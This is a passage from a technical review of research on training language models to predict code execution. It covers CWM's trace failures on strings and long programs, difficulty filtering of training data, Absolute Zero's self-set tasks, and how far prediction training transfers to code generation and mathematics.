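CWM then went through supervised fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens, followed by reinforcement learning on four kinds of task: fixing issues in repositories, solving contest problems, solving them with tools, and mathematics. None of these tasks was output prediction. CWM learned to predict execution by imitating traces. Qin and colleagues group it with CodeReasoner as a method that rewards only the final answer, but the two models learned this skill differently. CWM's failures therefore show what can go wrong after imitation at a very large scale, and cannot be attributed to a final-answer reward for output prediction.

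In CWM's trace format, each step gives the variables just before a line runs, then the line itself. For `f("a7b3")`, the first eight steps are:

| New or changed variables | Line about to run |
|---|---|
| `s` is `"a7b3"` | `def f(s):` |
| none | `total = 0` |
| `total` is 0 | `for c in s:` |
| `c` is `"a"` | `if c.isdigit():` |
| none | `for c in s:` |
| `c` is `"7"` | `if c.isdigit():` |
| none | `total += int(c)` |
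| `total` is 7 | `for c in s:` |

The real format also lists unchanged variables, with two dots in place of their values. The whole run takes 15 steps, compared with three printed lines in StepCodeReasoner. CWM writes both columns itself, so it can give a variable the wrong value or choose the wrong line.

Meta reports that CWM scores 94.3% on CRUXEval outputs. When other researchers had the model answer through a trace, it scored lower, at 85.0% in *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) and 79.65% in tests by Qin and colleagues. In the latter tests, a Qwen2.5-Coder model of the same size scored 83.22% with one worked example and no further training, so imitating traces did not give CWM an advantage. Meta's higher score may come from letting the model reason in words.

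### Failures with strings

Rahmani examined each of CWM's errors. On CRUXEval, 680 of 800 answers were right, 114 were wrong, and 6 traces hit the length limit. Strings made up 46% of the expected outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. CWM got about 22% of string outputs wrong, compared with about 7% of all other outputs. The pattern was similar on HumanEval's programs, where strings were 17% of outputs and 44% of wrong answers, though that 44% is only 14 errors.

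Many of these mistakes involve Python's built-in methods. In one, the program strips certain characters from the end of a string and should return `'XQuery 2.'`, but CWM answered `'XQuery 2.2'`. The 73% figure groups errors by the type of the output, not by cause. For example, one program removes letters from a list while looping over it and then returns a string, and Rahmani catalogues that error under lists.

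To isolate the effect of strings, Rahmani tested functions nested inside one another. A program of depth 3, for example, might join the letters of a word with hyphens and then alternate their case twice. Rahmani first tested 25 string functions separately and kept the 15 on which CWM was at least 90% accurate. It averaged 95.3% on those. The results for nested functions, with 100 programs at each depth, were:

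| Depth | CWM's accuracy | Expected if each function failed independently |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

The last column assumes 95.3% accuracy at every function. CWM did far worse, so each function must be harder to predict when its input comes from another function.

With seven other data types, including lists, dictionaries and numbers, CWM stayed at 100% at depth 5. Rahmani tested only ten programs of each type, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% would get all ten right about one time in nine. Getting all 70 right is stronger evidence, but the functions for these types were also easier. Those for numbers do things like doubling and halving, and one for single characters returns its input unchanged. The string functions can make their inputs much longer, since inserting hyphens twice turns six letters into 21 characters. The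 string tests also had a limit of 4,000 tokens, half that of the others, and the results do not separate traces that hit the limit from wrong answers. CWM therefore struggles with these string programs, but the comparison doesn't prove that the data type is the reason.

Rahmani's explanation is tokenization. CWM's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which combines common sequences of characters into single tokens, so the same characters can become different tokens depending on what surrounds them. One CRUXEval program splits `"a-.-.b"` wherever the separator `"-."` occurs. The separator is one token on its own, but the longer string becomes the tokens `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.` and `b`, so the model has to work out that each separator starts in one token and ends in the next. CWM answered `['a', '-', 'b']` instead of the correct `['a', '', 'b']`.

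This account fits the error and would explain why nesting hurts accuracy, since each function can rearrange the tokens that the next one receives. But it remains an inference, because no experiment changed the tokenizer. Rahmani rewrote the programs whose output CWM had predicted incorrectly, putting intermediate results into separate variables and replacing some string methods with loops over single characters. This recovered 5.4 points on CRUXEval but only 3 to 5 points on the nested string functions. The small gain on the nested functions is not strong evidence against tokenization, because the loops replaced only searches, counts and replacements of a single character, which those functions rarely use. A better test would be to run the same functions on lists of single characters instead of strings.

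### Traces that run out of room

A trace with one step for every executed line can become very long even when the program is short, for example when the program has nested loops or loops over a string of more than 30 characters. An 8,000-token limit cut off the trace for under 1% of CRUXEval programs but 4.1% of HumanEval runs, nearly as many as the 4.5% that ended in a wrong answer.

Rahmani attributes these failures to the length of traces that write out every state, not to mistakes in following the program, but at least one case looks different. The program loops over `numbers[index:]` while inserting items into `numbers`. Python copies the slice before the loop starts, so the loop ends normally and the correct output is a list of three numbers. Rahmani wrongly describes this as an infinite loop caused by the growing list. CWM's trace probably ran out of room because CWM failed to end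 the loop, in which case a larger limit would not have helped.

### Losing the place in a long program

Rahmani also tested whether CWM could track variables over many steps. Each program gives five variables small whole numbers, then shuffles them repeatedly with lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. The programs contain 8 to 128 shuffles and no strings, branches or calculations. An answer is right only if all five final values are right.

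CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. The model usually applied each shuffle correctly but wrote the wrong line next, for instance `c, a, b` where the program had `b, a, c`. Everything after that was wrong, even though the model only had to copy the line from the prompt. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, so that CWM had to predict only the values, accuracy after 128 shuffles was 90%, or about one mistake in every 1,200 shuffles.

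The result shows that CWM can carry values forward reliably when each step starts from a complete written record of the last one. It is weaker evidence about ordinary programs, which also change the values they carry. The copying problem may also be unusually severe here, because the model can easily lose track of its position in a program with 128 nearly identical lines.

### What a different reward could change

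A reward looks like a good way to train a model not to lose track of which line it is executing. The correct line is already in the prompt, CWM can copy lines over short runs, and an interpreter can check each one. When ExecVerify rewarded correct answers about which line runs next, accuracy on such questions rose by more than 20 points. But those programs were short, and Rahmani did not train a model on the long ones. Ordinary software could also supply the next line. In a program without branches, it only has to read the lines in order, and at an `if` it could use the model's prediction of whether the condition is true.

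Developers fix the tokenizer before training begins, so a reward cannot change it. Reinforcement learning might still teach a model to work around the tokenizer, for example by writing a string out one character at a time before splitting it. Even at depth 5, there would be correct answers to reinforce. If CWM solved each depth-5 program 25% of the time, only 10% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct answer. However, the workaround makes responses longer, so it could turn wrong answers into truncated ones.

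Truncation depends more on the output format than on the reward. CodeReasoner learned to finish within its limit because it could choose how much to write. CWM's trace format requires a step for every line, so a model that follows it correctly cannot shorten its trace. CWM's training data also includes prose traces, which allow a model to summarise repeated passes through a loop. That works for a loop that adds up digits, but some loops have no shortcut, so the model has to work through every pass.

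Even rare mistakes make long runs unreliable. If a model makes one mistake in every 1,200 steps, it completes 128 steps without error 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 43% of the time. To complete 10,000 steps with 90% reliability, it could make only one mistake in about 95,000 steps. Better rewards could reduce the error rate, but longer programs need a lower rate to maintain the same reliability.

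## Training runs that vary the programs and tasks

The training programs affect what a model learns, as does the reward. Researchers have varied how hard the programs are, where they come from, how many inputs accompany each one and which other tasks the model is trained on. These experiments are less well controlled than the reward comparisons, and several used no reinforcement learning.

### Programs that are too easy or too hard

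Before building ExecVerify's training set, Tang and colleagues sampled 15,000 items from each of two older training sets, SemCoder and CodeI/O. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved about 70% of the sampled SemCoder items in a single attempt, without extra training. Even strong models such as QwQ-32B failed on 52.1% of the sampled CodeI/O items. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) include CodeI/O programs in *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 task generators with adjustable difficulty. Tang and colleagues note that strong models score poorly on those programs even at the easy settings.

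Items that are too easy or too hard are wasteful in both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a group of responses that are all right or all wrong produces no update. In supervised fine-tuning, an easy item teaches the student an explanation it could have written itself, and an item too hard for the teacher yields no explanation that passes the answer check.

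However, how much of SemCoder is wasted depends on how the 70% accuracy is spread across items. If the model solved every item 70% of the time, only 6% of groups of eight would be entirely correct. If it always solved 70% of the items and never solved the rest, no group would produce an update. The waste is more certain for CodeI/O, since a small model will rarely solve what a much stronger one cannot.

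Some of those unsolved items may also be faulty. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, designed a filter with this in mind. They built Guru, a set of 92,000 problems in six subjects, one of which, "simulation", consists of input and output prediction on CodeI/O programs. A weaker model (Qwen2.5-7B) and a stronger one (Qwen3-30B) each attempted every problem 16 times. Cheng and colleagues dropped a problem in any of three cases:

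- The weaker model solved it at least 15 times.
- The stronger model never solved it.
- The weaker model solved it more often than the stronger one, which they took as a sign that the stored answer was wrong and that the weaker model had memorised the mistake.

Of about 12,100 CodeI/O problems that reached this stage, 3,700 survived. That loss of 69% fits what Tang and colleagues found.

Removing easy problems can also make a model worse at some tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, once with the full range of difficulty and once with mainly hard ones. Training on the hard set raised accuracy on AMC competition problems from 52.1% to 58.4%, and on the more difficult AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 21.7%. But it lowered the score on HumanEval from 82.3% to 73.1%, a difference of about 15 of the benchmark's 164 programming problems. On the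 harder code-generation problems in LiveCodeBench, the two models scored almost the same. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a more balanced spread of difficulty may transfer better. They ran this test only on mathematics, so it is not known whether training only on hard programs would make a model worse at writing simple ones.

### How ExecVerify builds its programs

ExecVerify's training set is based on CodeReasoner's. For CodeReasoner, QwQ-32B wrote short programs around Python's built-in methods, with no filter for difficulty. Tang and colleagues built ExecVerify's set in four steps.

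1. QwQ-32B again writes the programs, from prompts that become more demanding in stages. The simplest ask for a single method call, later ones for several calls combined, and the hardest for `if`, `for` and `while` blocks nested up to three deep. In the final set, 65% of the programs come from the hardest level and 21% from the simplest.
2. QwQ-32B writes an input for each program, then rewrites it to produce others. In one example, it replaces `" hello world "` with the random string `"E2NC97aoEt"`, which the program strips away completely. This step brings the total to about 480,000 pairs of a program and an input.
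3. The interpreter runs every pair. Those that crash, take too long or produce very long output drop out, which leaves 393,000.
4. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B attempts each remaining pair ten times. Tang and colleagues keep only the pairs it solves at most three times, or 119,358 in all.

The programs that remain are still short, averaging ten lines, with about 1.4 branches and fewer than one loop.

The rule sets no minimum number of successes, so it also keeps programs that the model failed all ten times, although Tang and colleagues describe these items as challenging but solvable. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. A program that the model solves half the time on average has a 17% chance of being kept.

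A filter that looks too strict may still suit this training, because the ten attempts come from the model before its warm-up, and the warm-up makes it considerably better at output prediction. A program it solved three times in ten before the warm-up could be of middling difficulty when reinforcement learning begins, and GRPO's update is largest for programs of middling difficulty. Programs that were already of middling difficulty before the warm-up might by then be too easy.

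Tang and colleagues tested the design by removing one part at a time and training on 15,000 examples. One version dropped the requirements for nesting and combined calls, another used a single basic input for each program, and the third skipped the difficulty filter. Each part improved output prediction on both CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench.

These tests suggest that hard programs give a student model better explanations to copy. They used only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't test the main argument for filtering, which is that it avoids groups that produce no update in reinforcement learning. Testing that would require reinforcement learning runs with and without the filter. The closest available comparison is between the runs without a warm-up in CodeReasoner and ExecVerify, but it can't settle the question because the number of examples also changed.

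Tang and colleagues also compared ExecVerify's programs with those from SemCoder, CodeI/O and Jung and colleagues' trace-based set. They took 15,000 examples from each, had QwQ-32B write all the explanations, and fine-tuned the same model on each set. ExecVerify's programs gave the best results on both CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench result is more persuasive because CRUXEval's functions closely resemble the training set.

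### Synthetic functions and competition code

Qin and colleagues object that such synthetic functions contain too little logic to be of much use for training. Their example from ExecVerify's data has no branches or loops. It adds 3 and then 4 to a set, copies the set at each stage and checks that the copies are as expected.

CodeThinker's training data came from solutions on LeetCode, a site for practising competitive programming. Qwen3-32B wrote 15 inputs for each of 1,673 functions of at least five lines. Of the resulting 25,095 pairs, 10,132 ran successfully and passed other checks. Removing code that closely resembled the benchmarks left 9,142 examples from 651 functions, or about 14 inputs per function. The prompt stated that inputs need not cover boundary values, so cases such as an empty list may be scarce.

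To show that their LeetCode examples are harder than ExecVerify's, Qin and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 500 examples from each source. It scored 48.2% on the LeetCode examples and 53.4% on ExecVerify's. With samples of this size, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The 53.4% is also odd because Tang and colleagues kept only examples that this same model had solved at most three times in ten, so it should score well below that on them. A different prompt could explain some of the discrepancy, but Qin and colleagues may have drawn their sample from an unfiltered version of the data. If so, the comparison is weak evidence of how hard ExecVerify's actual training examples were.

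It is also unclear which source trains a better model, since Qin and colleagues' reruns of CodeReasoner and ExecVerify suggest that each source helps most with programs like its own. A direct test would use the same method to train one model on each source, with equal amounts of data, and then evaluate both models on a benchmark that resembles neither source.

### More functions or more inputs

A fixed number of training examples can cover many functions with a few inputs each, or fewer functions with many inputs each. Qin and colleagues tested this tradeoff by halving their dataset in two ways. The figures are accuracy in percent.

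| Training data | CRUXEval outputs | LiveCodeBench outputs | REval outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions, all inputs | 76.88 | 86.30 | 84.52 | 82.57 |
| Half the functions, all inputs | 74.18 | 80.54 | 81.57 | 78.76 |
| All functions, half the inputs | 73.73 | 79.87 | 79.69 | 77.76 |

Removing inputs from the training set lowered the score by 4.81 points, and removing functions lowered it by 3.81. Both reduced sets contain about 4,570 examples, though the second has half as many functions as the first. These results suggest that, on a fixed budget, a model gains more from additional inputs than from additional code, but the paper concludes the opposite.

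Swapped labels could explain why the table contradicts the conclusion, but the accompanying text also says that removing inputs did more damage, so the error is more likely to be in the inference.

But it would be hasty to draw the opposite conclusion, because the results from training on the two reduced sets differ by about four problems on CRUXEval, three on LiveCodeBench and twelve on REval. Qin and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary from run to run, and choosing a different half of the functions might have changed the order.

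The ExecVerify ablation provides some evidence that extra inputs help. It also kept the number of examples at 15,000, and a mixture of original and rewritten inputs did better than one basic input per program. Several inputs may help because the model cannot answer just by recognising the function. In the running example, `f("a7b3")` is `True` and `f("a7b4")` is `False`, so only the digits determine the answer. But rewriting also made the inputs somewhat harder, which alone could explain the improvement.

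The loss of four to five points from either kind of halving is easier to accept, though some of it may come from shorter training. If the number of passes through the data stayed at three, as in Qin and colleagues' standard setup, halving the examples also halved the number of updates. Extra passes could partly make up for that.

### A model that sets its own tasks

Filtering tasks by difficulty only once, before training, becomes out of date as the model improves. Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.) measures difficulty throughout training and has the model write new tasks to suit its current ability. The same model proposes and solves the tasks, which cover output prediction, input prediction and program writing.

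For both kinds of prediction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the output. For program writing, the proposer takes an existing program and writes several new inputs and a short message describing what the program does. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, and must write a program that also gives the right outputs for the hidden half, which discourages it from merely listing the known answers.

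Training starts from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. Valid tasks are stored, and each prompt to the proposer includes a few of them and an instruction to write something different. This training uses no human-written problems, although the underlying model had already been trained on a great deal of human code.

The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does. Let $s$ be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. For a valid task, the reward is

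$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues say that this favours tasks of moderate difficulty, at which the solver occasionally succeeds. A short calculation gives the level more exactly. If the solver makes $n$ attempts and each succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

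The first term is the average of $1-s$, and the second removes the cases in which every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the average reward is:

| Solver's true success rate | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The reward is highest for tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. These are harder than the tasks that produce GRPO's largest update, which the solver gets right 50% of the time, and fairly close to the difficulty range that ExecVerify's filter selects.

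However, the success rate does not show why the solver fails. If a program returns `True` or `False` and the solver guesses at random, the proposer receives a reward of about 0.5, which is close to the maximum. A program can also be hard merely because it is tedious, such as one that multiplies long numbers. The instruction to write something different may limit such tasks, but the reward does not penalise them.

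Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three code-generation benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The scores are averages, in percent.

| Starting model | Code, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2, 54.9 | 18.8, 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6, 61.6 | 23.9, 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0, 63.6 | 20.2, 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0, 55.2 | 27.5, 38.4 |
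| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5, 31.6 | 3.4, 6.8 |

Every model improved on both averages. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, most of the gain in code came from LiveCodeBench, where its score rose from 19.9% to 31.7%. Its score on MBPP+, a set of simpler problems, barely changed. Its final code average of 61.6% is 0.3 points above that of the best comparison model trained on human-written coding problems. Zhao and colleagues also report that larger models gain more, but among the three Coder models this is true only of mathematics, since the gains in code were 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points from the smallest model to the largest.

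These results come from training on all three tasks together, one of which is writing programs, so the improvement in code generation is not evidence that output prediction alone would have the same effect.

The mathematics results are the most striking, because none of the tasks came from a mathematics dataset. Zhao and colleagues contrast the gain of 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models that other groups had trained to write code with reinforcement learning. The comparison is not quite fair, because four of the six had less to gain. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned and scored 37.0% in mathematics. The two that started from the Coder model improved by 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero gained much more than those two, but its final score of 39.1% is only about two points above that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

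Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to present a reasoned answer, which instruction tuning also teaches. The small gain for Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the benefit depends heavily on what the starting model has already learned. The Llama model also occasionally produced chains of thought that Zhao and colleagues found concerning, and they call for work on safety in this kind of self-directed training.

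### Mixing prediction with other subjects

Developers usually train a model on many kinds of problem at once, and simulating a program can be one of them. *RLVE* (2025), which presents 400 types of automatically checkable problem, argues for including such tasks even when ordinary software does them better. A sorting program is faster and more reliable than a language model, but working through a sort step by step may teach a model to break a problem into parts, check its work and backtrack.

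Cheng and colleagues tested how much training on one subject helps with another. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning on 3,000 problems from each of Guru's six subjects, once on each subject alone and once on all 18,000 problems together. The pattern was similar for both models.

| Subject | Effect of training on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Clear gains on easier tests, much smaller ones on AIME 2024 |
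| Code generation | Clear gains on HumanEval and MBPP, much smaller ones on LiveCodeBench |
| Science | Clear gains |
| Logic puzzles | Limited gains, with little or none on the hardest test |
| Simulation | Limited gains, with little or none on CodeI/O |
| Questions about tables | Limited gains |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen so much mathematics, code and science in earlier training that reinforcement learning on almost anything brings out what they know. Simulation was less familiar, so it needed its own training examples. If that is right, better mathematics scores after training on programs, as in Absolute Zero, do not show that following a program teaches mathematics.

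A model trained on all six subjects did about as well on each as a model trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better, so adding simulation to a mixture seems to do little harm to the other subjects. But the mixed run used six times as many problems, so the result doesn't show that simulation examples help more than the same number of extra mathematics or code problems. Each test had at most 200 problems, so small differences mean little. The published heat map scales its colours separately for each test, so a strong colour can represent a small gain.

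Cheng and colleagues then trained on the whole of Guru and compared the result with other models that had started from Qwen2.5. Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL had trained mainly on mathematics, and General-Reasoner on mathematics and science. The scores on the three simulation tests, in percent, were:

| Model | CodeI/O | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru, 7B | 15.6 | 71.3 | 61.7 |
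| General-Reasoner, 7B | 7.1 | 56.5 | 63.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7B | 5.1 | 65.9 | 69.4 |
| SimpleRL, 7B | 6.6 | 58.3 | 56.3 |
| Guru, 32B | 12.6 | 88.8 | 80.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | 3.8 | 82.4 | 71.1 |
| SimpleRL, 32B | 9.8 | 67.8 | 72.6 |

The Guru models are ahead on output prediction at both sizes, as one would expect if models need examples of simulation to learn it. But Guru also contains about 18,000 code-generation problems, which may explain part of the lead. The input-prediction results fit this pattern less well. At 7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on mathematics, beat Guru by almost eight points, even though Guru's training included input prediction.

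The CodeI/O scores are low throughout, and the larger Guru model scored lower than the smaller one, which would be strange if the test measured only the ability to follow code. The checking script may partly explain these results. Cheng and colleagues list simulation among the subjects in which a script compares the model's answer strictly with a stored one. If the script checks input predictions this way too, it rejects every valid input except the stored one.

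More recently, *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) isolated the effect of adding execution data to a training mixture, though it used continued pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers ran 1.3 million program files in 14 languages and recorded their execution traces. They then trained a three-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of synthetic coding material, once with these traces and once without.

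| Benchmark | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting traces (TraceEval) | 0.75 | 12.10 |
| CRUXEval outputs | 38.5 | 40.8 |
| CRUXEval inputs | 37.8 | 37.7 |
| HumanEval | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| MBPP | 31.0 | 38.6 |
| Code generation in Go | 17.8 | 53.6 |
| Code generation in Java | 21.6 | 32.6 |

Gupta and colleagues built TraceEval, which measures how much a predicted trace overlaps with the real one. The model improved greatly on TraceEval, slightly at predicting outputs and not at all at predicting inputs. Similarly, ExecVerify's model improved most on the kinds of questions it was trained on.

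The large gains in code generation are less reliable than they look. Gupta and colleagues found that MBPP scores depend heavily on whether a model keeps the benchmark's unusual function names, so a change in the training mixture can shift the score without changing how well the model programs. The Java scores are also inconsistent. The paper reports both 23.0 and 0.0 for what appears to be a single model, trained on another part of their data. Adding the traces lowered the HumanEval score by 2.5 points, or about four problems.

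Traces alone were poor training data. After 10 billion tokens of them, the model reached 13.55 on TraceEval but only 31.6% on CRUXEval output prediction and 18.9% on HumanEval's programming problems. A model trained on the same amount of question-and-answer material about code scored 32.6% on CRUXEval output prediction and 42.7% on HumanEval.

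## Tests of transfer after training only on prediction

Transfer means improvement on a task that the training did not reward. Several groups have tested models that learned to predict execution and then received no further training. Almost all of these models started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Some improved clearly on other tasks that require working out a result step by step, but their code generation barely changed.

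### Other programming languages

Qin and colleagues trained CodeThinker on Python alone and tested it on CRUXEval-X, which translates the CRUXEval problems into other programming languages. Average accuracy on output prediction across 17 languages rose from 41.29% to 44.40%, and it did not fall in any language.

Two languages account for more than half of that gain. Ruby rose by 20.00 points and C++ by 10.75, while the other 15 rose by about 1.5 points on average. Those 15 include Python, the language of the training data, which rose by 1.75. The typical other language gained about as much as Python, which suggests that the skill carries over well, but Python's small gain on this benchmark left little to carry over.

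The paper also gives a larger figure, 6.70 points over six languages, but those are the six with the largest gains. The jump in Ruby is also suspicious, because the untrained model scored 28.88% in Ruby but 47.75% in JavaScript and 48.38% in PHP, and training brought Ruby up to the same level as those two. Training on Python may have fixed a fault in how the model presented its Ruby answers, rather than taught it much about Ruby. All 17 languages improved, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the problems are translations of one another.

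Tang and colleagues tested ExecVerify on six of these languages, and it beat its untrained base model in each.

### Libraries, classes and other questions about execution

To test code that calls external libraries, Tang and colleagues adapted BigCodeBench, a code-generation benchmark. They used each task's reference solution as the program and took an input and output from the example in the task description. Removing tasks that involved randomness or file access left 241. The untrained model predicted 56.0% of the outputs correctly, ExecVerify 64.7% and the untrained 32-billion-parameter model 70.4%. Training with a warm-up and a final-answer reward produced about three quarters of ExecVerify's gain.

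The total gain of 8.7 points, or about 21 problems, is transfer, since ExecVerify's training programs rarely use libraries. The gain is only about a third of the 24.6 points the same training added on CRUXEval. The smaller gain is unsurprising because careful tracing doesn't help much when the model hasn't learned what a library function returns.

CodeThinker's results on other questions about execution are weaker. Its training rewarded only output prediction, and accuracy on CRUXEval input prediction rose from 67.0% to 69.0%. On REval, Coverage rose by one point and State by four, while Path fell by almost three.

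More surprisingly, CodeThinker's gain in output prediction did not carry over to code organised into classes. Training raised accuracy on REval's ordinary functions by 10 points over the untrained model's best prompt, but accuracy on classes fell slightly, from 71.1% to 69.7%. The training data contained only single functions, and CodeThinker's response format, which splits a function into consecutive blocks, may not suit a class with several methods well.

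### Predicting a test's output from a description

In *CODERL+*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared several models on both predicting and writing code. One was CodeBoost, which uses reinforcement learning on input and output prediction alone. For contrast, they also trained a model using GRPO with a reward based on whether the programs it wrote passed unit tests. The figures are percentages.

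| Training | Output prediction | Test outputs | Code average | HumanEval | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 88.4 | 50.6 | 34.3 |
| CodeI/O | 57.2 | 41.3 | 51.6 | 86.0 | 41.7 | 27.2 |
| CodeReasoner | 78.5 | 65.1 | 57.7 | 88.4 | 50.0 | 34.8 |
| CodeBoost | 67.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 87.2 | 53.3 | 34.6 |
| Unit-test reward | 66.0 | 48.4 | 60.9 | 87.2 | 60.0 | 35.4 |

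The "Test outputs" column gives scores on LiveCodeBench's test output prediction task, in which the model predicts the output from a problem description and an input, without seeing a program. This is much like executing a program by hand, except that the instructions are in English.

CodeReasoner gained 16.3 points on this task, nearly as much as the 17.7 it gained on output prediction. This is the strongest transfer in any of these tests. CodeBoost gained 3.2 points.

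Jiang and colleagues attribute CodeReasoner's result to its warm-up on explanations from a stronger teacher model. CodeBoost had no such warm-up and gained less, which fits that account. But learning from a teacher is clearly not enough, since CodeI/O also learned from a teacher's explanations and its score fell by 7.5 points. OlympicCoder and OCR-Qwen-7B, which had learned to write code from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, scored only 31.1% and 28.3%. The content of the teacher's explanations and the reinforcement learning that followed probably both matter. Testing CodeReasoner after its warm-up alone would help separate their effects.

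### Code generation

CodeReasoner's large gains in prediction did not improve its code generation average, which went from 57.8% to 57.7%. CodeBoost's average rose by 0.6 points, mostly because of LeetCode. The LeetCode scores in the table are consistent with a test of 180 problems. If so, CodeBoost solved about five more problems than the untrained model.

Other comparisons give similar results. They use different benchmarks, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

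| Comparison | Training | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | CodeReasoner | 63.4 | 62.6 | −0.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | StepCodeReasoner | 63.4 | 64.8 | +1.4 |
| Qin and colleagues | CodeThinker | 72.23 | 72.36 | +0.13 |
| Tang and colleagues | SemCoder | 51.0 | 52.1 | +1.1 |
| Tang and colleagues | CodeI/O | 51.0 | 49.0 | −2.0 |

StepCodeReasoner has the best result for reinforcement learning on prediction, and Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to execute code makes a model better at writing it. The average improvement of 3.5% they report is relative to CodeReasoner, which scored below the untrained model in their tests. Compared with the untrained model, StepCodeReasoner gained 1.7 points on HumanEval, 1.5 on MBPP and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench.

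These differences are very small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a rise from 88.4% to 90.1% is about three problems. If we treat the benchmark as a random sample of possible problems, a score near 88% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is larger than the gain. The 90.1% figure may also contain a small error, because the paper describes a single deterministic answer to each problem, and no whole number of problems out of 164 gives 90.1%.

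StepCodeReasoner improved on all three benchmarks, so step rewards may transfer slightly better than final-answer rewards. But in the same table, CodeReasoner's scores fell on all three, while Jiang and colleagues found its HumanEval score unchanged and its LiveCodeBench score half a point higher. Changes of about a point evidently depend on who runs the test.

CodeThinker's gain of 0.13 points is effectively zero. Its score rose by 1.1 points on MBPP but fell by 0.8 on MBPP+, which uses much the same problems with many more tests. If the model had become better at writing correct programs, its MBPP+ score should not have fallen.

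The untrained model already solves most of HumanEval, which leaves little room for improvement. LeetCode leaves more room, since training with the unit-test reward raised the score there from 50.6% to 60.0%. CodeReasoner's score of 50.0% on LeetCode is therefore better evidence of weak transfer than any HumanEval result.

CodeI/O is the only method with a large change, a decline. But its score on output prediction also fell in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, from 60.8% to 57.2%. Because the model did not get better at predicting execution, its result isn't evidence about whether that skill helps with writing programs. The decline looks more like general damage from the training.

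### Mathematics

CodeThinker's largest reported gain outside programming is in mathematics. Without any mathematical training, its average over five benchmarks rose 5.33 points, from 43.26% to 48.59%. Two of the benchmarks account for about 85% of the total gain.

One test of transfer is AIME 2024, a math competition with 30 problems. CodeThinker solved seven, and the untrained model solved four. If every problem were equally hard, two models of the same ability would differ by at least three problems about 40% of the time by chance.

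The other is MATH, a large collection of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 55.60% to 68.18%. This gain of 12.58 points is hard to reconcile with the gain of only about 2 points on MATH500, a representative subset of 500 of those problems. The trained model scored about the same on both, as expected, but the untrained model scored about 12 points lower on the full set, far more than chance would normally produce. The untrained model's score on MATH is therefore probably too low, perhaps because the script failed to find some of its answers.

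If the true gain on MATH was about 2 points, the average gain across the five benchmarks falls from 5.3 points to about 3, and AIME accounts for 2 of those remaining points. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose by 2.0 points. Some improvement in mathematics is therefore plausible, but considerably less than the reported average.

Even a real gain might not come from a better understanding of programs. CodeThinker's training lengthened the model's average reasoning from 693 to 1,118 tokens, and longer reasoning alone could help with mathematics. Cheng and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on almost any subject improved scores on easier mathematics tests. Isolating the effect of tracing programs would require a comparison with a second model trained for equally long on something else, such as logic puzzles.

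### From writing code to predicting execution

If tracing and writing programs draw on the same skill, training a model to write programs should also make it better at tracing them. Jiang and colleagues tested this by asking models for the final value of every variable in a program. Training models to write programs that pass unit tests improved their performance on this task by only about 4%.

In one example, a loop returns 3 on its fourth pass. Both the untrained model and the one with unit-test training left every variable at its starting value and predicted a return value of −1, as if the loop had never run.

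Output prediction improved a little more, from 60.8% to 66.0%, or by about 25 of LiveCodeBench's 479 problems, while the average for code generation rose by 3.1 points. In this run, training on writing code helped prediction more than CodeReasoner's training on prediction helped with writing code. However, test output prediction, where CodeReasoner had done so well, did not improve.

The same unit-test training had worse effects on two other models. Llama-3.1-8B's output-prediction score fell from 40.7% to 26.9%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's fell from 31.1% to 28.0%. These runs are weaker evidence about transfer, because neither model's average code-generation score improved. Jiang and colleagues attribute the Llama model's decline to unstable training.

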